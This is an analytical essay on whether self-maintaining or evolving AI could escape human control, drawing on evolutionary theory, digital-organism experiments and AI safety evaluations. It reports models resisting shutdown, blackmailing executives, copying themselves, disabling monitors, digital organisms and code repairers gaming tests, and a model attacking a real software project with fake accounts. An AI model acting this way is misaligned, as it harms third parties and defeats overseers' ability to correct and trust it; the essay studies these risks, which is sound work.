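The argument treats an AI as a population of parts, including programs, chips and factories. Suppose one of the AI's repair programs orders slightly too many spares for the machines it runs on. Those machines break down less often, so a year later more of the AI's machines are running that program, although the AI never decided on this. Petillo compares such changes to cancer, which the immune system usually suppresses but sometimes fails to. The AI's position is worse in one respect, because a tumour harms the body, whereas a part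 that favours growth may help the whole AI survive, so the AI has less reason to resist it.

Humans also damage their surroundings as they expand, but they have some reason to stop because they depend on those surroundings. Petillo thinks this dependence is why humanity has any hope of not destroying the natural world, and that a self-sufficient machine would have no such reason to stop.

Several readers of the summary thought that the whole argument depended on the fifth step. One objected that small errors need not build up into a disaster. Engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by leaving safety margins and adding backups, and a more intelligent AI should be better at this. A defender replied that a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft in flight despite layers of inspection, after two earlier crashes had given everyone strong reason to be careful. Control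 tends to fail in places nobody thought to check. An AI that learns also keeps changing, whereas an aircraft's design stays the same from one flight to the next.

The Boeing example shows only that control sometimes fails. The fifth step depends on the stronger claim that control must eventually fail in a particular direction and that nothing can correct the failure. Petillo supports this claim by comparing two physical systems. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the random movements of its molecules average out, but when three bodies orbit one another, a small measurement error grows until any forecast is useless. If an AI's effects on the world are more like the three bodies, the AI cannot predict them for long.

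However, control does not always need prediction. A thermostat can keep a room warm after someone opens a window, without any forecast that the window would open. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts that no system can counteract every possible disturbance, but distinguishes being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal. To keep the valley's air breathable, an AI would need to detect a fall in oxygen and be able to reverse it, but would not have to foresee every cause. Landry and Ellen could answer that selection might replace the parts of the AI that regulate oxygen with parts that ignore it. Somebody would therefore have to protect the regulating parts, which is a real difficulty, but the objection does not show that protecting them is impossible.

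Some supporters say the argument is provably true, while Petillo claims only that it is plausible and does not try to prove the fifth step. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability* describes a project to express part of the argument mathematically. Explaining the model to Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for picking up new fields quickly, took eight hours of conversation. Without a proof, the fifth step is a conjecture about how fast harmful changes arise compared with how fast an AI could find and undo them.

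An older objection challenges the fourth step. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that competition between things that copy themselves is not enough for evolution to build anything complicated. The copies must also differ in ways that affect how much they reproduce, and those differences must pass faithfully through many generations. Designers could prevent such evolution in tiny machines by encrypting their instructions so that one wrong digit would scramble all of them. Every working copy would then be exact, so selection would have almost no differences to act on.

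There are two good replies. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a single step of selection may be enough for a disaster. If one machine lost the circuit that makes it stop copying itself, its descendants could multiply without limit. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* observes that new code can come from sources other than copying errors, just as bacteria can take in DNA that already worked in other bacteria. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, adds that code spreads between machines much faster than living things reproduce. A colony that learned to cope with a new climate would have to change its own software, so encryption could protect only the parts that it never needed to change.

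An AI that cared about people might foresee the problem. One reader imagined a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon and kill everyone he loves. He would kill himself first and, if he could, make sure that no other werewolf ever reached the village. An AI that shared human concerns and accepted the nine steps should likewise shut itself down. A defender of the argument replied that if the AI decided it could not protect people, it might turn to something else it cared about, such as its own future. This reply is weak for an AI that cares about people above all, because shutting down would prevent a hopeless future for them. It is much stronger for the colony, which has cared about its own future from the start.

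The seventh step deserves more attention than it gets. Petillo treats it as uncontroversial, noting that making silicon wafers involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But factories keep those conditions indoors, so machines and organisms might have incompatible needs inside a factory and still share a planet. There is some conflict outdoors, because the damp, oxygen-rich air that suits crops and people makes steel rust. However, painting the steel to protect it would take far fewer resources than changing the atmosphere.

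Petillo thinks sceptics must explain why machines would leave any part of the living world alone forever, given that selection never stops. That asks too much of them, because anyone who calls an outcome inevitable has to rule out the alternatives, including machines that do most of their growing in space. But the farmer could be in serious trouble long before any of this was settled. Solar panels and maize both need sunlight, so a colony that kept spreading across the valley would ruin the farm even if it never altered the air.

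*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction to the theory, says that the theory applies to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems and that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it. The theory makes no exception for systems with installed goals. If the irrigation controller grew into an industry that mined its own metal and made its own chips, its parts would be under the same pressure as the colony's, even if its makers had given it an excellent goal. The theory does not apply to the controller while it still needs a chip factory that people run.

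## How breeding and natural selection shape self-maintaining systems

Landry and Ellen's argument begins with machinery that maintains itself, but they attribute the eventual disaster to selection among its parts. Self-maintenance and selection can each happen without the other. A mule keeps itself alive for decades but almost never has offspring, while a computer virus may make millions of copies of itself without doing anything to keep its computer running. Maturana and Varela left reproduction out of their definition of a living system because a unit must exist before it can be copied.

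Boudry and Friederich use the standard definition of natural selection, from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which has three conditions: the members of a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. The definition does not mention self-maintenance, and a single colony of machines on the farmer's land does not meet its conditions.

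Suppose instead that many colonies copy themselves, and that one in a hundred is greedier and leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest. After 48 generations about half of all colonies will be greedy, and after 100 generations more than 99% will be. This can happen without any colony becoming greedier during its own existence or wanting to outnumber the others.

Some of the danger that people attribute to self-maintenance may therefore come from selection. *Instrumental succession* goes further and treats reproduction as the ultimate goal of all organisms with brains, because natural selection shaped their other goals to serve it. On this view, even staying alive is a means to reproduction. An enactivist could reply that a bacterium needs sugar now, regardless of its evolutionary history. These views can both be right, since the bacterium's need explains why sugar is good for it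 and selection explains why it can find sugar.

### Whether competition will make AI selfish

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will act on AI whether or not it maintains itself. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, there will be many AI systems, some will do better than others, and later systems will keep features of the successful ones. That satisfies Lewontin's conditions. Selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when the beneficiary is a relative or is likely to return the favour. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI that surpasses people in every kind of thinking. AI generations can also follow one another very quickly. The irrigation controller would be under this pressure too, since manufacturers copy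 the models that sell.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed the aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion follows only if nobody is directing the selection.

They make this more precise with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" of evolving populations. Each dimension measures how closely a population matches the textbook case of natural selection in one respect, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents or how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. AI differs from the textbook case in several ways. Developers borrow from one another's systems, so lines of descent mix. They sometimes redesign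 a system from scratch instead of changing it gradually. Most importantly, they can foresee some of the effects of a change, and they decide which systems to release.

Only the last of these differences is reassuring, since borrowing genes has helped bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might do something similar: work out what abilities it needs to survive, then find code that provides them.

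Boudry and Friederich call present AI domesticated, meaning that humans control its reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing with other models in the wild. By the same criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Biologists disagree about the word. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, object to the usual assumption that domestic species are those under human control. But whatever the arrangement is called, the important question for AI is who decides which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich also point out that domestication does not make a system safe. An army could select AI for lethality, just as people have bred some dogs to be vicious.

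A clever AI might also work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it does not apply to the colony, whose concern for its own existence comes from self-maintenance and needs no selection. A colony that understood its situation would therefore have a motive to deceive its breeder from the first generation.

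Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear of superintelligent AI "going feral", or reproducing without human supervision. Even then, selection need not be blind, because intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. This is little reassurance about the colony, which would presumably plan for whatever kept it going.

### What digital organisms evolved

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from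 an open environment and human control erodes.

Neither scenario requires genes or cells. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a version of an AI system could count as successful if people reuse it or build on it more than they do other versions. Researchers have bred software this way for decades. A recent project, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs made from basic mathematical operations until they rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

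The best evidence on ecosystem scenarios comes from older experiments. In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. He started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Random mutations changed the code, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make room. Ray set no standard of success other than survival and replication.

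Programs only 45 instructions long soon appeared. Some programs lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's, which made them parasites. Hosts then evolved immunity to the parasites, parasites evolved ways around the immunity, and hyperparasites appeared that exploited the parasites. Some later programs could copy themselves only by cooperating with others, and cheats evolved that took advantage of them. None of these programs could spread to real computers, because they were written in a language that only the simulated machine could run.

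Tierra helps to separate the dangers of self-maintenance from those of natural selection. Its programs did not maintain themselves, since the simulated computer kept them intact until a routine called the reaper deleted them. Parasites and cheats still evolved, because the programs were copied with variations and competed for limited memory. That kind of exploitation evidently does not depend on autopoiesis.

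Avida, a later system, gave each digital organism its own protected memory and rewarded it for solving logic problems by running it faster, which let it replicate faster. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once wanted to study how organisms cope with mutations without letting them get better at replicating. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

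Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so they passed the test but replicated quickly everywhere else. He made the test inputs as random as those outside. Organisms then evolved to solve the rewarded problems only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test by chance and replicated faster afterwards. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

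These organisms did not understand tests or want to deceive anyone. Ofria controlled which of them survived, but his rule favoured any traits it failed to detect.

Breeding can go wrong even more simply if the breeder measures the wrong thing. *The artificial life lesson* describes how researchers used GenProg, a program that evolves repairs to software, on a sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg changed the program to return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

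### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider breeder scenarios less likely than ecosystem scenarios to end in catastrophe, but not safe. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. AI breeders will select for cognitive ability, which could make AI better at deceiving and escaping people, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Humans control animals largely because humans are more intelligent, and breeding AI for intelligence closes the gap between AI and humans.

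A standard equation from evolutionary theory shows what this argument requires. If offspring resemble their parents, the average value of a trait z changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the number of offspring an individual leaves and w̄ is its average. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Let z be how easy a system is to control. If developers mostly copy the cleverest systems, and cleverer systems are harder to control, the covariance is negative and control declines with each generation. Developers can push it back up by refusing to copy systems that disobey, though only as far as they can detect disobedience.

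Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, doubts that intelligence and control are linked in this way. For decades, programmers have selected chess computers for skill, and the machines now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He condensed the essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. The letter calls the authors' view of how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is "overstated".

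Chess is a favourable example for Boudry, because skill at chess doesn't help a system get around a restriction on internet access. Skill at programming may well help, and developers select for that too. But Boudry's main point is that a system able to escape may not want to. He thinks the desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Self-purposing AI would be an exception if the enactivists are right, because the colony would have such a desire from the start, and breeding it for intelligence would supply the ability to escape.

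*Evolvable AI* also objected that nobody controls AI's reproduction. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and hobbyists, customers and criminals all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that domestication was always like this, with thousands of farmers breeding medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that everything will evolve into one selfish type. On this view, a criminal who selects AI to evade filters is also a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims. That may explain the harm, but AI bred to evade filters would also be unusually well prepared to survive outside human control.

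In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents write modified versions of themselves, and agents that do well on tests are more likely to produce successors. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard this as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry notes that people chose the tests, so people still decide which agents count as successful.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by how it behaves, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If people then use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Müller et al. add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.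 They think such copying could lead to an ecosystem scenario, although they do not think evolution produced these abilities.

In *What Does AI Want?*, a further response, Boudry grants that judging AI by its behaviour is risky, but points out that breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also rejects his opponents' appeal to the precautionary principle, by which they mean preparing for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. He argues that avoiding a technology also does harm, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Even so, he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is.

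### One colony, a bred line and a wild population

While only one colony exists, competition with other colonies cannot make it greedier or more cunning. It will have the faults its engineers gave it, and it may break down before it can correct them. Any danger comes from self-maintenance itself or from selection among the colony's own parts. Substrate-needs convergence would begin with that selection.

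But a colony that wants to persist may not stay unique. If it counts a copy as a continuation of itself, a second colony in the next valley improves its odds of survival. If each colony independently has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given decade, the chance of losing both is only 1%. Self-maintenance could therefore give the colony a reason to reproduce, and selection would follow if the copies differed.

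The farmer might instead breed colonies, copying only those that water the fields well. That would favour useful colonies, as breeding did with dogs. But the farmer would also like machines that rarely need repairs and can get through a storm without help, and those would be the hardest to stop. Breeding for intelligence may or may not weaken control, but breeding for self-maintenance almost certainly would, because a colony that is better at looking after itself needs the farmer less.

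A breeder can instead select for dependence. Domestic silk moths can hardly fly, and they depend on people to raise their young. The farmer could likewise favour colonies that need a part that only the farmer supplies. These colonies would still have purposes of their own, as silk moths do, but a neighbour whose colonies needed less attention would have lower costs.

If the colonies copy themselves freely, even the farmer's efforts to remove them select among them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape the control. Suppose 1% of colonies are good at hiding. Each year the farmer finds and scraps 95% of the ordinary ones but only 20% of the hiders, and the survivors multiply until the valley is full again.

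| Culls so far | Share of colonies that hide well |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 98% |

The first cull removes 94% of all colonies, but the fourth removes only about 22%. A cull that starts before any hiders exist could still remove every colony it targets.

Boudry expects a long arms race in such a case, not the end of the world. Computer viruses and the software that detects them have been adapting to each other for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Domesticated AI could help hunt down feral AI. One reader of the essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so escaped AI might stay fairly docile. It might at first, but docility would fade if docile systems left fewer copies of themselves.

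The comparison with parasites also understates the danger from the colonies. A parasite dies out if it kills all its hosts, but the colonies could survive without the farmer. Cyanobacteria, an example from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, fit the colonies better. When they evolved photosynthesis, the oxygen they released made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. The cyanobacteria did not need those organisms, and their own success put no pressure on them to stop releasing oxygen.

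Software may reach this stage without maintaining itself at all. The Brighter Side of News reports that *Evolvable AI* treats self-maintenance and open-ended evolution as two separate thresholds, and that people still provide the maintenance. A bacterium has to keep itself alive in order to divide, but a program can spread across servers that other people repair and power. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage". They would check for five things:

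- the ability to make copies or start new instances without human help;
- changes that persist from one version to the next;
- ways for new variation to arise, such as rewriting its own code;
- pressures that favour some versions over others;
- access to an outside environment, through a web browser or a robot, for example.

They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry, which is close to what finally worked for Ofria. Removing even one item from the list makes a difference. If the colonies could only copy themselves exactly, they might still overrun the valley, but a method that reliably stopped one colony would keep working on all the others.

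## What experiments with artificial agents show

No artificial system yet produces its own parts as a cell does, so nobody has tested a fully self-purposing AI. Heylighen thinks engineers are not ready to build one as adaptive and sensitive as an organism. He adds that a better theory would not be enough, because even a bacterium routinely uses physical and chemical details that nobody can yet supply.

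Researchers therefore experiment with stand-ins. Some give a language model a store of energy or money, and a rule that it dies when the store runs out. These agents can do a great deal, but they learned from human writing before anyone gave them a need, so their reactions to hunger may be borrowed. Other researchers train small networks from scratch to keep a simulated body in balance. In that case the need does shape what the agent learns, but the agent may have only two possible actions. In both cases a programmer wrote the rule that makes the need matter. (The programs in Tierra and Avida evolved but did not maintain themselves, so they tested something else.)

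### Language models that need energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents based on eight language models into a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares with food scattered over it. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and a piece of food supplied 50. The program removed any agent that ran out of energy. Agents could also send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their instructions gave these rules but no goal.

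When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially. The instructions listed reproduction among the available actions, so this is weaker evidence of a drive to reproduce than it may seem. In a more crowded world with a limit of 60 agents, those running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving around once they had enough energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Both groups faced the same survival rules, so the rules alone did not determine how much an agent explored.

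The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, the researchers told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north, and warned it that the way led through poison that would soon kill it. The published averages and spreads fit six trials of each kind per model, which gives these counts:

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was playing a game | Went for the treasure through poison |
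|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Some agents put their own survival first. One apologised to its neighbour, explained that it needed energy, and attacked. But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of its six trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were as peaceful as the small models, so these results offer little support for Masumori and Ikegami's suggestion that larger models are more aggressive.

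GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one when the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. With so few trials, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If the effect is real, its meaning is disputable. Masumori and Ikegami think the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, because the model behaved differently once it was told it was playing a game. However, the added sentence did not change the agent's energy or its chance of dying, so a survival instinct like an animal's should not have weakened.

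The treasure test is also ambiguous. On a safe path, seven of the eight models went for the treasure every time, and GPT-4o-mini did so in half its trials, so the poison clearly deterred some of them. But even the agents that obeyed got only about half as far through the poison as on the safe path, presumably because it killed them. An agent that cared only about the treasure could reasonably refuse to set out, since dying would prevent it from bringing the treasure back. To show that an agent valued its life more than its task, the poison would have to act only after the agent had delivered the treasure.

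### Six agents on the open internet

Masumori and colleagues later ran a less artificial experiment, OpenLife, in which six language-model agents had to pay for their own computation. Funding began as a fixed balance of $600. No agent earned enough to keep going before its funds ran out, so from 9 May 2026 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami.

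The agents did adapt to being poor. Early on, the system woke sami every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its identity file around a greeting to the next self that would wake. When mass posting brought little response, the agents turned to building relationships and to writing that only they could produce. They also designed a procedure for surviving the loss of a computer, in which an encrypted copy of a member could move elsewhere only after the group agreed that the member's host had died.

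Nobody gave these agents a task, so OpenLife could not show whether they would put survival ahead of an assigned task. They had chances to exploit others, and the researchers saw no harmful escalation, seizing of resources or attempts to escape containment. That is mildly encouraging, but six agents over twelve weeks make at most 72 agent-weeks. If the chance of serious misconduct were 4% in each agent-week, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in all 72. People also controlled the money, watched what the agents did and could stop any of them.

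The agents may also have been harmless partly because they were not very good at surviving. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that was good at solving problems it was given was much weaker at finding the problems it had to solve to survive. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. More capable models have since been released, so repeating the experiment might give different results.

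It is also unclear how much of the agents' behaviour came from having a budget. In late April the researchers deleted the default instruction against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. The number of unprompted messages from the agents then rose steeply. The researchers made other changes too, and say they cannot cleanly separate emergent behaviour from behaviour that the new description suggested. A language model told that it is alive can draw on a great deal of human writing about how living things behave.

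### Whether needs lead to helping

The small homeostatic agents avoid this problem, because they have read nothing. Kingson Man, who had argued with Damasio that vulnerability could be a basis for empathy, tested a simple version of the idea with Naoto Yoshida. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave each agent a drive D, a number that grows as its energy moves away from a healthy level. An agent learns from the reward

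r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁),

where β is a positive constant and t is the time step. The reward is positive when the agent's condition improves and negative when it gets worse.

The simplest experiment copies a study in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Only one agent, the possessor, can reach the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which cannot feed itself. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it gets food. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

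Possessors with only their own needs rarely passed food, and their partners starved. Giving the possessor a direct reading of its partner's hunger made no real difference. It began to share only when Yoshida and Man changed its drive to

D = D(possessor) + w · D(partner), with w = 0.5,

so that the partner's hunger counted as half as bad as its own. A possessor with this combined drive but no reading of its partner's state passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. One with both learned to pass food when the partner was hungry.

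Whether the possessor shares its food depends a good deal on w, the weight it gives its partner's hunger when its own hunger counts as a penalty of 1. If it is well fed and its partner is hungry, passing the food removes a penalty of w but carries a 10% risk of hunger for itself, an expected penalty of 0.1. Looking one step ahead, it should share whenever w is above 0.1. But if both are hungry, eating removes a penalty of 1 and passing removes only w, so at w = 0.5 it eats first. A colony with this sort of concern for the farmer might be generous in good years and look after itself in bad ones.

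Yoshida and Man found the same pattern when the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. The pair lasted about 350 steps on average if the possessor could only perceive its partner's state, about 2,150 if the partner's state affected the possessor's own drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 if the possessor had both the perception and the linked drive. In a third experiment, two agents moved freely around a field, and accidents occasionally left one of them unable to move. Again, only agents with linked drives learned to bring food to each other.

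In these experiments, having needs of their own and knowing about their partner's needs were not enough to make agents help. The programmers had to add concern for the partner, much as Man and Damasio had proposed a separate rule about empathy. The result does not prove that self-maintaining agents never learn to help. The reward measured changes in the agent's condition and gave nothing for extra time alive, so the possessor lost little when its partner's death ended the run. An agent that valued a long life might have learned to feed its partner for its own benefit, since its survival depended on the partner's.

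The agents could also learn to infer each other's needs from outward expressions, which is more realistic than reading a number. Each agent first learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then applied this to its partner. This worked because Yoshida and Man gave every agent the same way of turning energy into expression. The result supports Cannon's idea that similar beings understand one another more easily, but a machine of steel and silicon could not learn what a person's facial expressions mean by studying its own battery.

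### Misconduct by models with installed goals

Today's commercial models do not have to maintain themselves, yet some have acted to protect themselves in tests. Chin reviews the main results. In June 2025 Anthropic, Claude's developer, published a study of 16 models from several companies. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that the model would soon be shut down and that an executive was having an affair, and several models tried blackmail. Most of the 16 did something comparably harmful in at least some scenarios once the researchers had removed gentler options. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it.

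Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, ran a simpler test in which models worked through a series of math problems after a warning that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. Palisade later made the instructions clearer, which reduced resistance in most models, although xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

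The rates were lower in Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When o1 had a strongly worded goal and found notes about its coming replacement, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable the system that monitored it in about 5% of tests, and in less than 1% without the strong wording.

All these studies set out to produce bad behaviour, and critics think researchers have read too much into such work. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, criticised the field for anecdotes, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations. The institute compared the field to 1970s research that credited chimpanzees with sign language. Aengus Lynch, lead author of the blackmail study, told Transformer that the team had tried to make a shocking demonstration.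 If a model emailed the chief executive instead of attempting blackmail, the team added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane.

A year later, in July 2026, an unstaged incident occurred while the institute was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and did no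 real-world harm.

The institute then replayed the situation in simulation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, and either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

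Models also differ a good deal. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The attack was already close at that point, so the 83% does not measure how often the model misbehaves in general. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had looked for research sabotage by four leading models that spring and confirmed no cases.

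Mythos 5 treated a stranger's software as a means of finishing the task people had given it, though nobody was threatening to switch it off. An irrigation controller with no wish to survive would cause the same kind of trouble if it drained a neighbour's well to keep its own fields moist.

### Instrumental reasoning, imitation or role-play

Chin attributes the self-protective behaviour to instrumental reasoning and reports Palisade's suggestion that training encourages it. Developers often reward models for correct answers in mathematics and coding, which may teach the models to get around obstacles, including instructions.

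Masumori and Ikegami put more weight on imitation. People often write about danger, scarcity and competition, and a model that learns to predict their writing may pick up their habits of self-preservation. On this view, the model has learned something like a survival strategy that it can use in any setting, although it has never needed one to survive.

Boudry attributes the behaviour to role-play. His essay for Human Progress quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romantically in a romance novel. If the behaviour is role-play, it should disappear when the story is removed, whereas a habit learned by imitation should also appear in dull situations.

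These explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | Instrumental reasoning | Learned survival habits | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will finish the task just as well | Less resistance | Little change | Little change |
| The same incentives without the dramatic details | Little change | Little change | Less resistance |
| Convincing evidence that the situation is real | Little change | Little change | Less resistance |

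A model with survival as a goal in itself would behave much like one with learned survival habits. A model with that goal should keep resisting shutdown after it has finished its task, however the prompt is worded, and even when this interferes with its other goals. Nobody has shown such a consistent pattern in a current model.

The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o's response to the word "game" fits the role-play account, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the new wording. In Palisade's tests, models resisted shutdown more when they were told they would never run again. A purely instrumental account does not easily explain this, because a model whose only goal was to solve its mathematics problems would lose nothing more by staying off after the test. The result fits either of the other two accounts, since people write about death as worse than sleep.

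Anthropic later trained Claude on principles of AI safety and on stories about well-behaved AI, and the blackmail rate in its test fell from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. That the stories helped suggests that what a model reads about AI affects its own behavior. But the training may also have changed what the model was trying to achieve, and so given it less reason to resist.

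Role-play is least convincing as an explanation when we look at whether the models treated their situations as real. In the blackmail study, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, which would fit role-play, but it continued despite evidence that they were real. According to The Indian Express, the institute never saw it make the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. Honest confusion would produce some errors of each kind, so the institute calls this motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue.

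It makes little difference to the victim whether a blackmailer is playing a role, but the explanations call for different remedies. Promising a successor would help only with instrumental reasoning, and better stories would help mainly with the other two explanations. Chin points out that the remedies can also be narrower than they look. In tests after blackmail declined, Anthropic still found models secretly tampering with code and helping users commit fraud.

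### Whether language models avoid unethical steps

Heylighen claims that language models have no drive to survive, and makes the stronger claim that they "will simply not make" unethical continuations. He argues that such continuations are highly improbable because most of the authors the models learned from follow ordinary moral norms.

This is false as a general statement. Models from several developers attempted blackmail, and Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project. The argument fails partly because plausibility depends on context. Blackmail is unlikely in a business email but likely in a story about a desperate employee who has just discovered a secret. After models have learned from text, developers also train them to succeed at tasks, so the most probable next step is no longer just what a respectable author would write.

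The risk of unethical behavior also grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a seriously unethical step each time it acts. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the same risk per step, an agent that runs a farm for a season is therefore much less reliable than a chatbot that answers one question.

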